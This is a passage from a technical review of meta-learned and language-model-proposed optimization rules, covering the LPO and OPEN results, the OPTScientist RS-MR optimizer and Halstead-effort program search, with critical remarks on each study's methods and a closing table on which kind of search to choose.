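For LPO, o3-mini started from the hand-made rule PPO. Its first suggestion on Ant crashed. The second, a repaired version of the first, scored 0.975 against PPO's 0.970, and the team ended up choosing it as the best. It charges nothing until $\log r$ passes ±0.2, and then a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. Here is how strongly each rule pushes an action's probability up or down, with PPO's limit ε at 0.2:

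| Advantage | Ratio r | PPO | Winner on Ant | Winner on MinAtar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 | −3.55 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.55 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.97 | −1 |

The Ant winner is a small edit of PPO, but it behaves differently. It never quite stops raising the probability of a good action, and once the ratio for a bad action falls below about 0.6, it pushes that action's probability back up. LPO's network had learned much the same behavior, although o3-mini was never shown that network.

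The MinAtar winner stops raising the probability of good actions at a ratio of about 1.19, almost exactly PPO's limit, but it has no limit on lowering the probability of bad ones. The code multiplies a positive factor by the advantage and replaces negative results with zero, so the penalty disappears whenever the advantage is negative. The rule still meets the three conditions, but it has lost PPO's protection for actions that look bad only because of a poor estimate. The model's comment on that line covers only the enforcement of non-negativity, but an auditor who tests $A = -1$ will find the problem immediately.

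The proposals stay close to their starting rule because the search tries few changes, and most changes to a working rule make it worse. For OPEN with memory, the best proposal was a variant of Adam that appeared early in the search. Later attempts to use more of the inputs did worse. Staying close to the starting rule probably helps on new tasks, since people had already tested PPO and Adam on a wide range of problems. But the approach needs a starting rule, and the team found no suitable one for LPG, so it could not try proposals there.

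The comparison also favoured the proposed optimizers, because they used a learning rate that people had tuned separately for each environment, while the neural networks had no such setting. For the rules that started from plain gradient descent, that rate ranged from 0.00025 in the pole-balancing task to 1.17 in Space Invaders.

The proposals failed for OPEN without memory, where the printed code contains ordinary mistakes. The Ant version multiplies each update by one minus the layer's depth, which runs from 0 to 1, so the last layer never changes. It also divides by the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, which makes updates for an inactive neuron enormous. The MinAtar version starts by taking the square root of the gradient's size but keeps the learning rate tuned for the plain gradient, so a gradient of 0.0001 produces a step 100 times too large.

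The prompt may have contributed to the difficulty, because it defines the running average called 0.9 as 90% current gradient, while the Adam program in the prompt for OPEN with memory treats it as 90% past gradients. None of this suggests that a readable rule can't use 20 inputs. The model dates from January 2025, and newer ones may avoid such mistakes.

### The team's summary

Goldie and colleagues sum up the trade-offs as follows:

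| | Black-box learning | Same-size distillation | Smaller distillation | Symbolic distillation | Language-model proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Bad | Bad | Bad | Medium | Good |
| Scalability | Best | Good | Good | Bad | Medium |
| Samples needed | High | No extra | No extra | No extra | Low |
| Speed of meta-training | Slow | Slow | Medium | Medium to slow | Fast |
| Speed in use | Slow | Slow | Medium | Fast | Fast |

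"No extra" is a slight overstatement. Distillation trains on artificial inputs, but the team also ran the copies in the original environments to pick the best version.

The performance results come from a single meta-training run for each component and set of tasks. The team trained agents with 16 random seeds, which measures how much the agents vary but not how much results would vary if the search were repeated. Lion's search varied a lot from run to run, so repeating this search might change some of the rankings.

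The team's interpretability ratings are subjective. The team rated proposals above formulas because the language model explains its code in words, while formulas are full of odd constants. One formula contains `relu(1.60)`, which equals 1.6, and `sin(cos(relu(-0.06)))`, which equals 0.84. Software can simplify such expressions in seconds. An explanation in words can be wrong or leave out the important point, as the MinAtar comment does, so the gap between "medium" and "good" may be smaller than it looks.

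### Do simpler programs generalise better?

Goldie and colleagues conclude that symbolic distillation rarely improves performance. They present this as evidence against Chen and colleagues' claim that simpler programs tend to generalise better, although the two teams tested different things.

Lion's designers tested whether programs still worked on larger tasks. They did not test whether short programs generalize better than long ones with equal scores, or whether programs generalize better than neural networks, so these claims remain intuitions.

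Goldie and colleagues tested whether replacing a network with a formula improves performance. A faithful copy has the same faults as the network, so there is little reason to expect an improvement. They also chose the most accurate formula, not the simplest. Their software can balance accuracy against length, but formulas selected that way trained worse agents, which is some evidence against favoring simplicity, at least when copying networks.

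In the same study, however, the language model's short programs did best on new tasks for three of the four components where the team tried them. But these programs started from good human rules, and the optimizers among them used tuned learning rates, so their length may have had nothing to do with how well they did.

A fair test would be to take programs of different lengths that came from one search and scored equally well on the small tasks, and compare them on larger tasks. The logs of Lion's search would be a good place to start.

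### A typed language for optimizers

Many of o3-mini's proposals for OPEN crashed because the model could write any Python. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) have language models write optimizers in a small typed language instead. A type specifies what kind of object a quantity is, such as a single number, a matrix, or a list with one number per row. An optimizer like Muon takes four lines. The first declares that the program works on matrices, the second sets the momentum decay, the third updates the momentum `m`, and the last is `update = polar(m)`, where `polar` sets all singular values to 1, as Muon does.

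Before training, a compiler checks that `polar` receives a matrix, that row and block operations fit the data, and that the final update is compatible with the weights. It rejects programs that fail and translates the others into PyTorch. Lion's search had a similar filter but built its programs from basic mathematical functions. The larger building blocks used here make programs short from the start.

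An optimizer can compile and still not work. The line `update = 0 - polar(m)` has the right types but would make the loss rise. A factor that freezes the last layer could also compile.

The system runs a loop with four roles around the compiler. A "theorist" suggests an idea, a "designer" writes several programs from it, an "engineer" compiles, repairs and tests them, and a "reviewer" scores them for performance, novelty and memory use. If the programs keep failing in ways that suggest the language is too limited, the system can add a new building block. The compiler expands each new block into existing operations, so a reader can always trace what the block does.

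**The RS-MR optimizer.** The best result, RS-MR, modifies Muon. It first rescales each row of the momentum matrix, then applies `polar` to get $u_t$. Leaving out a clipping step, the update is

$$U_t = s_t\,a_t\,\frac{u_t}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 + 0.3\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rms}(m_t^2)}{0.1}\right)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and rms is the root mean square. The gates $s_t$ and $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and have a separate value for each block of the matrix. The slow gate $s_t$ averages how well the momentum has agreed with recent gradients, while $a_t$ measures how well the proposed update agrees with the current one. If both agreements stay at a cosine similarity of 0.3, each gate is about 0.88 and the block moves at 78% of full speed. At −0.3, each gate is about 0.12 and the block moves at 1.4%. (These figures assume that both gates use the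 constant 0.15.)

Li and colleagues say dividing by $\alpha_t$ prevents excessive updates, but $\alpha_t$ always lies between 1.15 and 1.3 because σ of a nonnegative number lies between 0.5 and 1. With momentum entries around 0.01, $\alpha_t$ is 1.15 at almost every step, so dividing by it has the same effect as lowering the learning rate by 13%. An auditor could delete the term, lower the learning rate and retest. The gates matter more because they scale blocks separately, which makes the singular values unequal. The proof that weight decay limits Muon's weights therefore doesn't apply without changes.

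The team tested RS-MR on nanochat, a public training program for small language models, using a model with 1.1 billion weights and about 3.15 billion tokens. AdamW handled the embeddings and all weights that are not matrices. The measure is bits per byte of unseen text, where lower is better:

| Optimizer | Bits per byte | Optimizer memory |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.7984 | 1,913 MB |
| Muon | 0.8029 | 1,906 MB |
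| AdamW | 0.8984 | 3,812 MB |
| Lion | 0.9201 | 1,906 MB |

RS-MR beats Muon by 0.57% and was ahead at every check during training. The team chose it from ten discovered optimizers using the same benchmark, which would normally exaggerate its lead. But all ten beat Muon, and the best five were almost identical, so the exaggeration is probably small.

A bigger problem is that the paper reports no repeated runs and no tuning of the older optimizers. AdamW trails Muon by about 20 times the margin by which Muon trails RS-MR, which suggests that AdamW's settings were poor. The paper's table also labels all ten optimizers "OpenEvolve-discovered", after a general program-search tool, and no experiment measures what the four roles contributed. RS-MR is readable, but the team has no theory for why it beats Muon, and its advantage needs an independent test.

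### Simplicity as a search objective

A search can also reward simplicity directly. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* does this with programs that predict a player's next move in 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. AlphaEvolve had to make the predictions accurate and keep the Halstead effort low. This is an old measure from software engineering, meant to estimate how hard a program is to understand. It counts operators, such as + or a function call, and operands, such as variables and constants. With $\eta_1$ distinct operators, $\eta_2$ distinct operands, and totals of $N_1$ and $N_2$,

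$$V = (N_1+N_2)\log_2(\eta_1+\eta_2), \qquad D = \frac{\eta_1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_2}{\eta_2}, \qquad E = D\,V$$

where $V$ is the program's volume, $D$ its difficulty and $E$ the effort.

The researchers discarded a program if another was at least as good on both training accuracy and effort, and better on at least one. Among the remaining programs whose accuracy on held-out games was within 0.005 of the best, they chose the simplest. Accuracy here is roughly the typical probability a program gave to the player's actual moves, and random guessing scores one third. Because the researchers used the held-out games to make this choice, the chosen programs' scores on those games may be slightly too high.

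Using readable code did not reduce accuracy here. The most accurate programs predicted people's behavior about as well as a recurrent neural network did, and predicted the behavior of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 better. The networks were small, with layers of 8 or 16 units, but the team tuned them carefully.

The simplest programs also suggested why some language models won more often than people. The program for people uses three numbers to track only how often the opponent plays each move, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses nine to track which move follows which.

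Halstead effort measures how much code there is to read, not how well a reader can predict its result. The divisibility test `(n * 171) % 256 <= 85` has three operators and four operands, so its effort is 1.5 × 7 × log₂ 7, or about 29. The ordinary test `n % 3 == 0` scores about 12. Both scores are low, but almost nobody can say why the first test works without an explanation. The measure also barely penalises the single subtraction that made FunSearch's rule c14 so hard to predict, but it penalises a long list of simple cases that anyone can follow.

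The effort score doesn't depend on what variables are called, so a misleading name doesn't raise it. It also counts a function call as one operator however much work the function does, so a search can lower the score by hiding complexity behind a single call. It is reasonable to use the score to choose between programs that perform equally well, but it can't replace testing them with readers.

In that test, outsiders would predict a component's decisions on new cases. Goldie and colleagues relied on their own ratings, Li and colleagues argued from the design of their language, and the rock-paper-scissors study used symbol counts. Herrmann and Pallez studied FunSearch's rules as outsiders, but they did not measure how well a group of readers could predict the rules' decisions. How much readable code helps people who did not run the search therefore remains a matter of judgement.

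### Which kind of search to choose

The table below combines these results with the earlier cases. "Few" inputs means about two to eight. Formulas worked with two inputs, struggled with eight and failed with 20, while language-model proposals still did well with eight simple inputs. A failure is minor if it wastes a training run that someone can repeat, and serious if it can damage equipment, hurt people or go unnoticed for months. The recommendations for serious failures are a judgement, since none of these studies varied the consequences of failure. The form of the component matters much less if the result can be checked completely, as it can for sorting.

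| Inputs | Memory | Starting rule | If failure is cheap | If failure is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | None | Yes | Language-model proposals | The same, then plot the whole function and prove the properties it must have |
| Few | None | No | A small network, then a formula copied from it | Use only the formula, after checking its properties by hand |
| Few | A few running averages | Yes | Search over typed programs | The same, then retest every simplification and keep the old rule as a fallback |
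| Many | None | Yes | A network, perhaps distilled into one of the same size | Cut the inputs until a program can use them, or keep the starting rule |
| Many | Learned | Yes | Compare a network with proposals on new tasks | A proposal close to the starting rule |
| Many | Learned | No | A network | A network only inside fixed, readable limits on what it can do, otherwise none |
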